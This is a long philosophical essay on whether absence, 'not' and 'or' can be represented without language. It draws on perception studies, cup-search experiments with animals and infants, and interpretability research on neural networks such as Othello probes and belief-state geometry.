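It is also hard to explain why the person in the café sees the absence of the laptop in particular, since the table has no piano on it either. Jean-Paul Sartre made this point in 1943 by describing a search for his friend Pierre in a café. Pierre's absence strikes him, but he can only think about the absence of the Duke of Wellington. On the closed reading, a picture of the bare table excludes the laptop, the piano and the duke equally. Something else has to single out the laptop, and the obvious candidate is its owner's expectation of seeing it.

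In *Seeing Absences*, Farennikova uses this expectation to explain how people see absences. She proposes that the visual system forms an image of the missing object in working memory and that this image fails to match what is in view. If a laptop is missing from a table, the image shows a laptop and the input shows a table, so neither contains a negation. Farennikova regards the mismatch as a way of literally seeing an absence, but one can accept the mechanism and deny that it has negative content, since a lock can fail to turn with the wrong key without representing the key as wrong.

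Whether the mismatch amounts to "not" depends on its effects. If it only surprises the owner and makes her look around, it has little of the role of negation. It may not even distinguish a missing laptop from one that has changed colour, because neither matches the image. It would come closer to "not" if the visual system could keep the rejected image and use it to work out where the laptop must be. The owner can certainly reason in this way, but she may be using thought rather than vision to do so.

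In 2020, Jorge Morales and Chaz Firestone presented an experiment that tested whether vision itself represents absences. They showed people pictures of objects with a part missing, such as a butterfly without one wing and a bicycle without a wheel. A dot appeared, and people pressed one key if it was on the object and another if it was on empty space. People responded fastest when the dot was on the object, slowest when it was on ordinary empty space, and at a speed in between when it was where the missing part should have been.

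The result suggests that vision treats the place of a missing wing differently from other empty places. Block explains this by two effects already known to psychologists. Vision often fills in missing parts of objects, and attention spreads more easily within an object than beyond it. On his explanation, the visual system represents a wing where there is none, rather than representing the wing's absence.

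Absences in other senses raise the same issue. Cavedon-Taylor argues in *Touching Voids* that the feeling of a missing tooth after an extraction does not fit Farennikova's theory. He suggests that this feeling depends on the body schema, the brain's model of the body's shape and position. This would explain why the gap can still feel like a missing tooth when the person no longer expects a tooth there. The explanation still involves a mismatch, but with a model of the body instead of an image in working memory.

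Rui Zhe Goh, Ian Phillips and Chaz Firestone (2023) found that people judge one continuous silence to be longer than two silences with the same total length, an illusion that also occurs with sounds. This suggests that people hear silences rather than merely infer them. But a person can hear a four-second silence without representing any particular sound as absent. *Empty space, silence, and absence* argues that experiences of silence are not experiences of absence, whether or not they are perceptual.

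The mismatch theory also has to explain how an experience of absence can be wrong. Baker-Hytch, in *Experiences of Absence that Get the World Right* (2025), asks about the accuracy of such experiences and leaves aside whether they are perceptions. Suppose the laptop is still on the table, under a newspaper. The owner's image of the laptop fails to match what she sees, so the mismatch itself is not an error. Her mistake is to take the laptop to be absent, which has negative content. That content could belong to a judgment that the mismatch prompts, which would explain why she reaches it so quickly. The evidence from visual search also favours this answer, because it suggests that vision registers the presence of a feature more readily than its absence.

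## Testing animals and infants for logical connectives

The owner of a missing laptop can see that a table is empty and work out where the laptop must be. In the third century BC, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus credited a hunting dog with reasoning of this kind. The dog is following an animal and comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing it. Chrysippus thought that the dog in effect reasons, "The animal went this way, that way or the other way. It did not go this way or that way. So it went the other way."

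If he was right, the dog has states that work like "or" and "not", and it carries out a disjunctive syllogism with three alternatives. But there are simpler explanations. The dog may just avoid roads where it has found no scent, which leaves only the third. Or it may guess that the animal took the first road, switch to the second when it finds no scent, and then to the third, considering only one road at a time.

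Michael Rescorla proposed a further explanation in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition* (2009). Some robots find their way by updating probabilities over a map, and he argued that the dog could be doing the same. If the three roads are equally likely at first and the dog's nose misses one scent in ten, finding no scent on the first road raises the probability that the quarry took the third from 33% to 48%. Finding none on the second raises it to 83%, which may be high enough that stopping to sniff the third would only waste time. Rescorla claimed that this explains the behaviour as well as a syllogism does. If so, the behaviour is not evidence that the dog reasons by syllogism.

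*The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016) describes a similar test that Watson and colleagues ran with real dogs in 2001. An experimenter carried a toy behind three screens and came out without it. A searcher that has found nothing behind two screens should hurry to the third if it concludes that the toy must be there. Children aged four to six sped up, but the dogs slowed down, as animals do when a search keeps failing. The dogs' behavior is as hard to reconcile with Rescorla's explanation as with Chrysippus's, since the probability that the toy was behind the third screen should also have gone up.

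Chimpanzees did little better when food was hidden in one of three tubes. They could look into each tube before choosing, although this took some effort. Call and Carpenter (2001) found that after seeing two empty tubes, the chimpanzees chose the third without looking into it on 14% of trials. Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues (2018), in *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?*, point out that after seeing only one empty tube, when the chimpanzees still could not know where the food was, they chose without looking further almost as often, on 12.5% of trials.

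### Two cups

Most later experiments use cups. In a task Josep Call introduced in 2004, the experimenter hides food in one of two cups without letting the animal see which, then shows that one cup is empty. The animal passes if it chooses the other cup. Some great apes, capuchin monkeys, lemurs, dogs, ravens and grey parrots pass. Mody and Carey gave 24 toddlers aged 23 months a version with a ball and two buckets. The toddlers went to the correct bucket on 78.5% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance.

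Every explanation of Chrysippus' dog also explains this success. Mody and Carey add another, which they call "maybe A, maybe B", in which the toddler represents each bucket as a possible place for the ball but does not connect the two possibilities. When bucket A turns out to be empty, she rules it out. She doesn't consider bucket B any more likely than before, but it is still possible, so she looks there.

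Call also tried a version with a third cup, which Jones and Call (2025) describe in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*. The experimenter hid food in one of two cups while the third stood untouched on the table, then removed one of the first two and let the ape choose between its partner and the untouched cup. When the removed cup was empty, the apes preferred its partner, which avoiding an empty cup would not by itself explain. When the removed cup contained the food, they had no preference. This lack of preference also counts against "maybe A, maybe B", because an ape that kept the two possibilities separate should still have thought that the partner might contain food. But an ape that makes a single guess and revises it could behave this way, and so could one that updates probabilities.

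### Four cups

Mody and Carey designed a harder task to distinguish between some of these explanations. They hid one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D. An adult then picked a cup, say A, and found it empty. The child could then choose one cup. The best choice was B, which had to contain a sticker, while C and D each had an even chance of containing one.

Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw later added trials in which the first cup contains a sticker, which a puppet wins. The second cup in that pair must then be empty, so the child should switch to the other pair. The explanations predict different results for the two kinds of trial.

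| How the child chooses | Chooses B after seeing that A is empty | Changes pairs after A's sticker is taken |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the cup already opened | 33% | 67% |
| Treats each cup as a separate possibility | 33% | 67% |
| Guesses one cup in each pair | 50% | 100% |
| Uses "not" and "or", where "or" means "at least one" | 100% | 67% |
| Uses "not" and "or", where "or" means "exactly one" | 100% | 100% |
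| Updates probabilities over whole arrangements | 100% | 100% |

The figures assume that the child makes no slips and chooses at random between cups that seem equally good. Three cups remain after the first one, so the chance levels are 33% for B and 67% for changing pairs.

A child who guesses might start with A and C. When she sees that A is empty, she moves her first guess to B. If she guessed B from the start, she has no reason to change. Either way, she treats B and one cup of the other pair as if she knew they contained stickers, so she chooses B half the time. If A's sticker is gone, her only remaining guess is in the other pair, so she switches to that pair.

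The last two rows are the same, so the four-cup task can show that a creature connects the two cups in a pair, but not whether it uses an exclusive "or" or probabilities.

Mody and Carey tested 96 children, 24 in each of four age groups. They first trained the children with a single cup and a pair of cups, hiding one sticker in the single cup and another in one of the pair. Only the single cup was certain to hold a sticker, so the children could choose it without ruling out another cup.

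| Age | Chose the certain cup out of three | Chose the certain cup out of four |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | 47% | 36% |
| 3 years | 60% | 58% |
| 4 years | 71% | 64% |
| 5 years | 72% | 76% |

All these results are reliably above 33%, except the youngest group's 36% in the four-cup task. These children still understood enough to avoid the empty cup, since the children in all groups chose it on a total of only 3 of 384 trials.

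The three older groups found the certain cup about as often when they had to infer it as when they had watched a sticker go into a single cup. Mody and Carey took this as a sign of deduction rather than just increased confidence. But Rescorla's explanation predicts the same result, because assigning probabilities to whole arrangements also gives B a probability of exactly 1 once A is known to be empty.

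A child might also choose B because the adult has just drawn her attention to that side of the table. Trials in which a sticker goes missing help to test this, because the child then has to leave that side. Jones and Call report that children do not do this reliably until they are five. They also report that two-and-a-half-year-olds in this version stayed with the pair on 72% of the trials that revealed an empty cup, twice the 36% that Mody and Carey found. If children who stay so often after an empty cup do not leave after a full one, attention may explain much of their success, and could also explain some of the success of the three- and four-year-olds in the original study.

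It is also possible that the youngest children had the concepts they needed but could not keep track of four cups. In *Language facilitates 2.5-year-olds reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, children were told which cup was empty, and even two-and-a-half-year-olds passed. They still had four cups to remember, so poor memory cannot fully explain the earlier failure. The spoken "not" helped them at an age when, according to Mody and Carey, children do not yet say "or". This suggests that these children could connect two alternatives before they had the word for it, and that they had more trouble using the sight of an empty cup.

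### Griffin the parrot

Pepperberg and colleagues gave the same tasks, with halves of cashew nuts as rewards, to Griffin, a grey parrot who had learned English words for objects, colours and shapes but none for logical connectives. He chose the certain cup on 53 of 60 trials with three cups and on 43 of 48 trials (about 90%) with four. His success rate with four cups was higher than that of the five-year-olds and far above the 50% expected from single guesses.

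Griffin had taken part in about 60 earlier trials with four cups and failed, because of an injured foot and a preference for green. During those trials he could have learned to choose the cup next to the empty one. The experimenters tested this by hiding a nut on only one side and showing him an empty cup on the other. He never chose the cup next to the empty one. In 6 of 8 trials he chose one of the two cups on the side with the nut, and in the other two he chose the cup he had just seen empty.

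In another series, one side had a nut and the other a sweet that he liked much more. When the experimenters showed him the empty cup on the nut's side, he could choose a guaranteed nut or an even chance of the sweet. He gambled on 5 of 8 trials, though the exact number means little because the experimenters had secretly put sweets in both cups on the sweet's side on two of these trials to encourage him. But he chose the cup next to the empty one on 94% of the ordinary trials in this series and on only 38% of the trials with a sweet, so he was not following a fixed rule of always choosing that cup.

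Pepperberg and colleagues do not conclude that Griffin has an "or". They point out that his visual memory is about as good as an adult human's, and that he may keep a small model of each side, with one symbol for each nut, and delete locations he sees are empty. This resembles the herder's folder of maps. Mody and Carey allow for the same possibility in children. Griffin's success makes it unlikely that the task requires words, but does not show whether it requires connectives.

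In 2025 Pepperberg and Hartsfield repeated the tasks with three more grey parrots, Athena, Pepper and Franco. According to *Replication In The Lab*, Pepperberg's article for the pet-food company Lafeber, all three did at least as well as five-year-olds. This rules out the suspicion that Griffin alone was exceptionally gifted. However, all four birds had already passed the two-cup task, and no independent laboratory has yet reported the same result.

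### Baboons and great apes

Ferrigno and colleagues (2021) made the task more like foraging. The animal, rather than an experimenter, chooses the first of the four cups to open, and then chooses again from the remaining three. It should try the first cup's partner if the first cup was empty, and switch to the other pair if it held food. Nine olive baboons in a zoo took part, and four passed the preliminary tests. Three of the four chose the partner of an empty cup more often than chance, and two did so more than half the time. After finding food, however, these three switched pairs no more often than chance.

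These baboons appear to reason with an "or" that means "at least one", which leaves open whether B has food when A does. Jones and Call describe another way to get part of this result. Suppose four cups stand in a row and an animal always chooses a neighbouring cup second. It would pick the first cup's partner every time it started at an end and half the time it started in the middle, or on 75% of trials overall, without inferring anything. It would do so just as often after finding food, so this habit can't explain why the baboons behaved differently when the first cup was empty. But it may have raised their scores on those trials.

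Jones and Call gave both versions to 19 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. When an experimenter opened the first cup, the apes stayed with the pair on 40% of trials after an empty cup and changed pairs on 69% after a full one. Both figures are close to chance, though the first is reliably above it. One young orangutan did much better when she made the first choice herself, staying on 92% of trials after an empty cup and changing on about 90% after a full one. But an animal can get these results by following the rule "change pairs if you find food, and otherwise stay".

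The rule fails if both pieces of food are in the same pair, so Jones and Call mixed in such trials. The orangutan made some of the errors that the rule would cause, and the apes as a group no longer did well on the ordinary trials. Jones and Call concluded that the four-cup task is beyond great apes, but added that long series of trials for small rewards may encourage animals to fall back on simple rules. Their result therefore shows that apes do not reliably reason this way under these conditions, but leaves open whether they can.

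### Simulating one possibility

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey explain such failures more generally, arguing that animals and young children have a "minimal" model of possibility. A creature with this model simulates one way things might be and treats the result as fact. If the simulation turns out to be wrong, the creature replaces it. Such a creature has no use for "or", because it never has two alternatives to connect. Leahy and Carey think people need to learn words such as "maybe" to develop a full understanding of possibility.

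Pepperberg and colleagues describe two findings that fit this proposal well. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2016) dropped a ball into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so it could come out of either of two openings. Two-and-a-half-year-olds and apes nearly always held one hand under one opening, although they could have covered both. The children never learned to use both hands in 12 trials. In a study by Rohwer and colleagues (2012), an experimenter told three- and four-year-olds that either a toy frog or a toy lion would go into a box out of their sight. When asked whether they would know which toy was inside, all of them said yes and named one.

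Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees on the cup tasks. Jones and Call report that most passed with two cups, but chose the certain cup on only 51% of trials with three. With four cups they chose the partner of an empty cup on 48% of trials and changed pairs on 85% after a full one. These figures are close to the 50% and 100% that guessing one cup in each pair predicts. (Leahy and Carey's proposal fits Mody and Carey's youngest children less well, because their 36% is nearer to 33% than to 50%.)

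Engelmann and colleagues nevertheless think that chimpanzees reason with probabilities, and an earlier experiment by Hanus and Call (2014) makes this plausible. Chimpanzees chose between a container that certainly held food and a group of containers in which only one did. They chose the certain container 44% of the time when the group had two containers and 78% of the time when it had four. A minimal creature would guess which container in the group held food and treat that guess as certain, so it should choose the certain container half the time whatever the size of the group. Leahy and Carey could reply that a creature is less likely to make a guess when there are four containers, but then they would have to explain why.

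Hanus and Call found that chimpanzees can tell probabilities apart only when one is more than twice the other, which would explain the results with four cups. After an empty cup, the probabilities are 1 for its partner and 1/2 for each of the others, and 1 is exactly twice 1/2. After a full cup, they are 0 and 1/2, and the chimpanzees usually change pairs. However, this pattern has not replicated well in other groups. Jones and Call's chimpanzees at Twycross Zoo did not adjust their choices to what the first cup contained, and a group in Edinburgh changed pairs on only about 25% of trials after a full cup.

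Engelmann and colleagues also found more direct evidence against the minimal model. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, a 2024 paper by Jones and Call, describes an experiment with two containers and one hidden piece of food. The chimpanzees acted to keep both containers within reach only if they had not seen where the food went. In a 2023 experiment, chimpanzees could protect two pieces of food from a human competitor. They were more likely to protect both when he might take either one than when they could tell which he would go for. A creature that simulates only one outcome would have no reason to prepare for a second. It is not clear why apes prepare for two outcomes in these experiments but not with the forked tube, though catching a falling ball with both hands may be hard for other reasons.

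Jones and Call's experiment in that paper is less decisive. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, and the experimenter then showed what was in the other cup and removed it. The chimpanzee could keep its cup or swap it for a visible piece of food half as large. Chimpanzees swapped more often when they had seen food in the removed cup, so they treated what was in one cup as evidence about the other. But an animal that had guessed that its own cup held the food would also swap once it saw the food somewhere else.

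Keeping two possibilities in mind is necessary for "or" but not sufficient. A chimpanzee that protects both pieces of food may have two simulations, each leading to an action. To represent "or", it would also need to use them as alternatives in further reasoning, for example by combining them with new information that rules out one or concerns both.

### Infants before speech

Searching in cups requires infants to plan and remember a lot, so Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) measured where they looked. They showed 12- and 19-month-olds animated scenes with two objects whose tops looked the same. The objects went behind a screen, and a cup then scooped one up with only its top visible, so it could have been either. The infants next saw which object was still behind the screen, and could work out which was in the cup. When the cup turned out to contain the wrong object, they looked longer,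 as infants usually do when something surprises them.

Infants' pupils also widened when they could work out what was in the cup, and their eyes moved towards the cup. This happened less in scenes where they had already seen which object the cup held. Adults who watched similar scenes reacted in much the same way.

*Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* tested 14-month-olds with the same kind of ambiguity. The infants watched someone repeatedly reach for a hidden object, which they could identify only by elimination. They later expected this person to choose the same object when it was visible. Infants can therefore use a conclusion reached by elimination to learn what someone likes, so the elimination is less likely to be part of a specialized procedure for finding things.

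The minimal model can explain much of this. An infant might guess which object is in the cup and change her mind if that object appears from behind the screen, so she would always end up with the right expectation. About half of her guesses would be right from the start, so her pupils should widen on roughly half the trials, but averaged over many infants, this would look the same as a smaller reaction on every trial. *A Continuity in Logical Development*, a later study of toddlers, notes that even if infants do consider both alternatives, they could represent them either with an operator for "or" or with a complete list of mutually exclusive models.

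Infants also appear to reason by exclusion earlier in tasks that measure looking than in tasks that require action. Pepperberg and colleagues report that infants pass the two-cup task at 17 months but not at 15. Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022), in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, looked for the same ability in a second task, where infants have to find out which object makes a machine work. Researchers who credit 12-month-olds with a disjunctive syllogism have to explain why infants cannot use it to find a toy at 15 months. The greater demands of searching are a reasonable explanation, but they also make it hard to tell whether a younger infant lacks the concept or only the ability to act on it.

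### Negation without a sign

Every explanation of the cup tasks requires a creature to register that a cup is empty. Mody and Carey suggest two ways it could do this without a sign for "not". It might cross the cup off, as the herder does when she throws out a map, or it might have the positive thought that the cup *is empty*. The second way works for cups but not for other things that a speaker can deny.

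José Luis Bermúdez developed an idea like the second one in *Thinking without Words* (2003). He argued that animals can use pairs of contrary concepts, such as "present" and "absent" or "safe" and "dangerous", which cannot both apply to the same thing at the same time. An animal that represents a lion as absent from the river thereby rules out its being there, although no part of the animal's thought means "not". If the animal also tends to go from "absent from the river" to "present in the wood", a tendency Bermúdez compares to a simple conditional, it can reach the conclusion of a disjunctive syllogism.

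Bermúdez's idea fits the buffalo's cells. It also gives an animal more than the closed reading does, because "absent" can be a mark rather than a blank. But contraries can both be false, as with "red" and "blue" in Jumblese, so an animal with only "hot" and "cold" cannot represent that something is not hot. "Present" and "absent" cannot both be false, which is why they suit the cup tasks well.

The more serious limit of contraries is that each concept needs its own. Someone who has "not" can apply it to any claim, including one she has never considered or one with several parts, such as "A and B both have lions". Pepperberg and colleagues suggest testing for this ability by teaching an animal that a certain object means food on the left and that anything that is not that object means food on the right. An animal that relied on contraries and had none for the object would have to form one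 or learn the other objects one by one. In several attempts to find this ability in infants, the infants learned the positive rule but not the negative one. So far, the evidence fits contraries and crossing out better than a general "not".

Recordings from monkeys show how a brain might represent absence with a distinct signal. Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder (2012) trained rhesus monkeys to decide whether a faint shape had appeared on a screen. Only after a delay did a cue indicate whether to respond to the shape's presence or to its absence, so the monkey had to remember its decision without knowing which movement to make. During the delay, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, fired more when the monkey had decided that there was a shape, while others fired more when it had decided that there was none.

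The second group of neurons actively signaled "no shape", and the monkey could use that signal with either rule. A brain could have represented "no shape" by the lack of any signal. The active signal resembles the "no lion" mark on a partial map and differs from Farennikova's mismatch, in which an expected image merely fails to fit what is in view.

But the monkeys only had to answer one question, and "no" can answer a question without being an operator on claims. To count as "not", the same signal would have to combine with other contents, for example to represent that a shape was present but not red, and change what the monkey inferred. The experiment did not test this. It is good evidence that the brain of an animal without language can have a positive state for absence, as Bermúdez's proposal requires, but this state could be one of a pair of contraries.

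### Relations that a picture leaves out

The cup tasks concern connectives, but Sellars also thought that a system that only pictures has other limits. In *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, Nelson argues that some birds exceed these limits, based on experiments by Smirnova and colleagues (2021) with crows and amazon parrots.

In the easier task, a bird sees a sample card and has to choose which of two other cards matches it, for instance in colour or size. Nelson thinks picturing is enough for this. In Jumblese, a bird could use bold type for large shapes and italics for small ones. It would then need only a tendency to choose the card whose name is in the same style as the sample's.

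In relational matching, none of the shapes or colours have to match. If the sample shows a cross and a square, the correct card might show a triangle and a circle, because both cards have two different shapes. The wrong card would have two triangles. The experimenters had trained the birds only on the easier task, but the birds still chose correctly on 73% of relational trials, compared with 75% of ordinary trials in the same sessions.

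Nelson notes that if a Jumblese picture represented these relations by putting two names close together for "same" and far apart for "different", the distance between names could no longer represent the distance between objects, which an animal needs to represent to find its way around. He suspects that any other arrangement would cause a similar problem. He also argues that "same" and "different" do not apply to objects directly. Two playing cards may be the same in suit and different in number, so whether they are the same has no answer until someone specifies the respect. Nelson concludes that the two words classify ways of characterizing things, as number words do on Gottlob Frege's view, and that a creature that responds to these relations has second-order representations.

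The point about distance is weaker than the point about respects. Jumblese has many other features available, and a writer could draw a line under two names to show that their objects have the same shape. But colour and size would each need a different line, and nothing in the picture would show what these lines have in common. Separate marks for each respect do not explain how the birds transferred what they had learned from one respect to another.

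A Sellarsian could still reply that the extra ability need not be a representation. A picture of two triangles already contains two names in the same style. If a bird's brain has one mechanism that detects when any two styles match, and another that compares the results for two cards, the bird will choose correctly. These mechanisms could belong to the method of projection, like the wiring that cancels the robot's generalizations. Nelson might answer that the result of the first comparison is a state that stands for sameness and that the bird then uses. That seems right, because the second comparison needs something to compare. So relational matching probably requires more than a picture of the objects on the cards, although the additional state may be quite simple.

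Nelson does not claim that the birds have connectives. He acknowledges in a note that Sellars, in *Mental Events*, seems to treat logic as the main difference between animals with and without language, and he leaves that objection for later work. He suspects that "logical" should cover more than words such as "or" and "not". But even if "same" and "different" count as logical in a wide sense, they are a pair of contraries and do not function as connectives. A bird that has them could represent two shapes as not the same without being able to deny that there is food in a cup, or to represent that there is food in one cup or another.

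## Whether neural network states picture or use connectives

Researchers must judge what a crow represents mainly from its behavior. With an artificial neural network, they can also record every internal state, change one, and observe the effect. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. Each unit adds up the activity that reaches it, and the total determines its own activity. The activity of the units at one point in the processing forms a list of numbers called the activation vector. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are close to what the designers want.

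People who ask whether a neural network uses logic may be asking whether it computes truth functions, whether it produces the words "not" and "or" in the right places, or whether any of its internal states has negative or disjunctive content. A "yes" to one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

Networks of simple units can compute any truth function. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described idealized neurons that either fire or stay silent. Suppose one unit fires when there is a lion at waterhole A, another fires when there is a lion at B, and both connect to a third. If the third unit needs only one active input to fire, it computes "or"; if it needs both, it computes "and". An input that prevents firing acts as "not". Conversely, *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) translates trained weights into formulas. A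 unit with the weights 6, 0, 0 and −6 becomes "*a*₁ and not *a*₄", because if true inputs count as 1 and false ones as −1, the weighted sum reaches its maximum of 12 only when the first input is true and the fourth is false.

However, the unit that computes "or" need not represent that there is a lion at A or at B. Its firing could just mean that the north of the valley is dangerous. The "or" may come only from our list of what makes the unit fire, as with the pond creature's flies and pellets. The unit's threshold computes the "or", and the network can't use that threshold outside this unit to join two other claims.

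A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. When it writes "The lion is on the hill or in the wood", its text contains the connective "or". That text then becomes part of the model's input. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes written-out reasoning as "externalized working memory". A model that reasons this way resembles Sellars's robot with "whenever" on its tape. The model and its text together have connectives, whether or not its activation vectors do.

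### Logical words in a vector

Suppose a network represents an object with three numbers, one each for red, blue and square, so that "red" is (1, 0, 0), "blue" is (0, 1, 0) and "square" is (0, 0, 1). In real networks a feature usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across many units, but the arithmetic is the same.

Adding "red" and "square" gives (1, 0, 1), which works as a conjunction, much as two styles on one name do in Jumblese. With two objects, the sum no longer shows which color goes with which shape. If we add a fourth number for "circle", a red square with a blue circle gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does a blue square with a red circle.

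"Or" is harder because halving the sum of "red" and "blue" gives (½, ½, 0), which could mean that the object is red or blue, or that it is partly red and partly blue, like a purple ball. The vector is the same in both cases, so the difference has to lie in what the network does with it. Evidence that rules out red should change the vector to (0, 1, 0) if it means "red or blue", but not if it means "purple".

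There are at least three ways to code "not red", and each has a drawback.

| Code for "not red" | Vector | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | (0, 0, 0) | Also means that nothing is known about the colour |
| Reversed direction | (−1, 0, 0) | Reversing "red and square" gives "neither red nor square" |
| Separate direction | (0, 0, 0, 1), with a new fourth number | Every feature needs a "not" of its own |

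The reversed direction handles double negation well, since reversing it again restores (1, 0, 0). But the negation of "red and square" should allow a red circle, which (−1, 0, −1) rules out. The separate direction resembles the "no lion" mark on a map.

A claim can also correspond to a whole set of vectors. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) uses lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents. "And" gives the vectors that two sets share, "not" gives every vector at right angles to a set, and "or" gives every sum of a vector from one set and a vector from the other. "Red or blue" is then the whole plane that contains both directions, including purple, the direction halfway between them. This differs from ordinary logic, in which anything that is purple and also red or blue must be purple and red, or purple and blue. Here, purple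 lies within "red or blue" but shares only the zero vector with either red or blue.

In *ActivationReasoning* (2025), a program detects concepts in a language model's activations and applies logical rules to them. The combined system has connectives, but the program supplies them.

### A game board in the activations

Othello is a two-player game on a board with 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so one move can change several squares. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the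 model had not simply memorized games.

They then trained probes, which are separate, simpler programs that learn to predict something from the activation vector, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, was wrong more than 20% of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code by replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. With these labels, a linear probe was wrong 0.4% of the time. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) later extended this research to several other language models.

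This code resembles the buffalo's cells. Each square has its own directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty", so the active direction both identifies a square and gives its state, without a separate predicate. The accuracy figures are for individual squares, so they don't show whether neighbouring squares have similar directions. Even if they don't, the counterpart of "next to" could lie in the weights that process certain squares together.

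The direction for "empty" is a real example of a reversed direction. Nanda and colleagues compared it with the direction for "played" on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite direction), and the average was −0.862. As with "present" and "absent", exactly one of "empty" and "played" is true of any square, so a network can code this pair without having a general "not".

A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from them. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the more complex probe of Li and colleagues was right about three-quarters of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg 2026) therefore calculates how well one can predict the board from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring captures. This record gave the right colour 80% of the time, while a linear probe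 for black and white managed only 74%, so that probe is no evidence that the network keeps track of captures. With the later code, "mine" and "yours", the linear probe reached 99%, well above the record's 81%.

Even information that goes beyond the obvious clues may have no effect on the output, so researchers test whether the network uses it by changing the state. Nanda and colleagues added a vector that should turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine", then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the added vector and 0.10 with it, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

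Li and colleagues had already found that such edits work even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the state isn't just an abbreviation for a list of earlier moves. Changing the item for one square also changes the predicted moves in the way that the mapping to the board requires. This distinguishes the state from three books on a shelf that match a boulder, a tree and a hut, because moving one of the books changes nobody's route.

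An intervention shows that a state can affect the output, but not that the output always depends on it. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, so some other process must help to produce them. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the moves late in the game.

### Places and dates

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could recover the locations of places, and the dates of people and works, from the activations of the 2023 language model Llama-2. Garg compared these results with predictions from the spelling of the names alone. The figures are *R*², the share of the variation that a method predicts, where 1 is perfect.

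| What is predicted | Spelling alone | Smaller Llama-2 | Largest Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The spelling of a place's name is surprisingly informative about its location, perhaps because place names often reflect the local language. The activations add a good deal of information beyond spelling on the scale of a country or the world, but no clear amount within New York, where names often include a borough or a street number.

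*World Properties without World Models* (2026) compares language models with an older technique that gives each word or named thing one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in texts. These vectors reached 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, matching some language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows how this can happen by proving that, in simple word-vector models, regularities in how words occur together produce circles for the months and curved sheets for places.

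These results weaken the claim that language models have a model of the world beyond associations in text. They weaken less the claim that the vectors form a map. Sellars did not require a map-maker to see the places on the map. Someone could draw a rough map of a country by counting how often people mention pairs of towns together, and the towns would still have helped to cause the map by influencing what people wrote.

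He did require the system to use the map. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) finds directions for time and space in the smaller Llama-2 and changes the model's behaviour by intervening along them, which is some evidence that the model uses them. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) finds directions for "above", "below", "left" and "right", and also intervenes on them. Its sentences, such as "The watch is to the right of the radio", describe a particular scene, so they are closer to the herder's map than stored facts about cities are.

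### Keeping alternatives open

A board or a map shows one arrangement. Other experiments are more relevant to "or" because they have looked for states that leave several possibilities open. For example, a machine might repeatedly print a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, while an observer starts watching at an unknown point. The observer can work out the probability that the machine is at each stage.

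| Digits seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first 0 was either the fixed one or a random one. A fixed 0 is always followed by a 1, but this one was followed by another 0, so it was random. The second 0 must then be the fixed one, and the next digit must be 1. This reasoning is a disjunctive syllogism, and the observer reached its conclusion by updating three numbers.

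The three probabilities always add up to 1, so each row corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call such a point a "belief state". They trained a small language model on a process with three hidden stages. The possible belief states for this process form a fractal, and a linear probe found the same fractal in the model's 64-number activation vectors. With another process, distances between the model's states closely matched distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95) but only loosely matched differences in next-digit predictions (0.31). The model's states therefore preserved distinctions that matter only for later digits.

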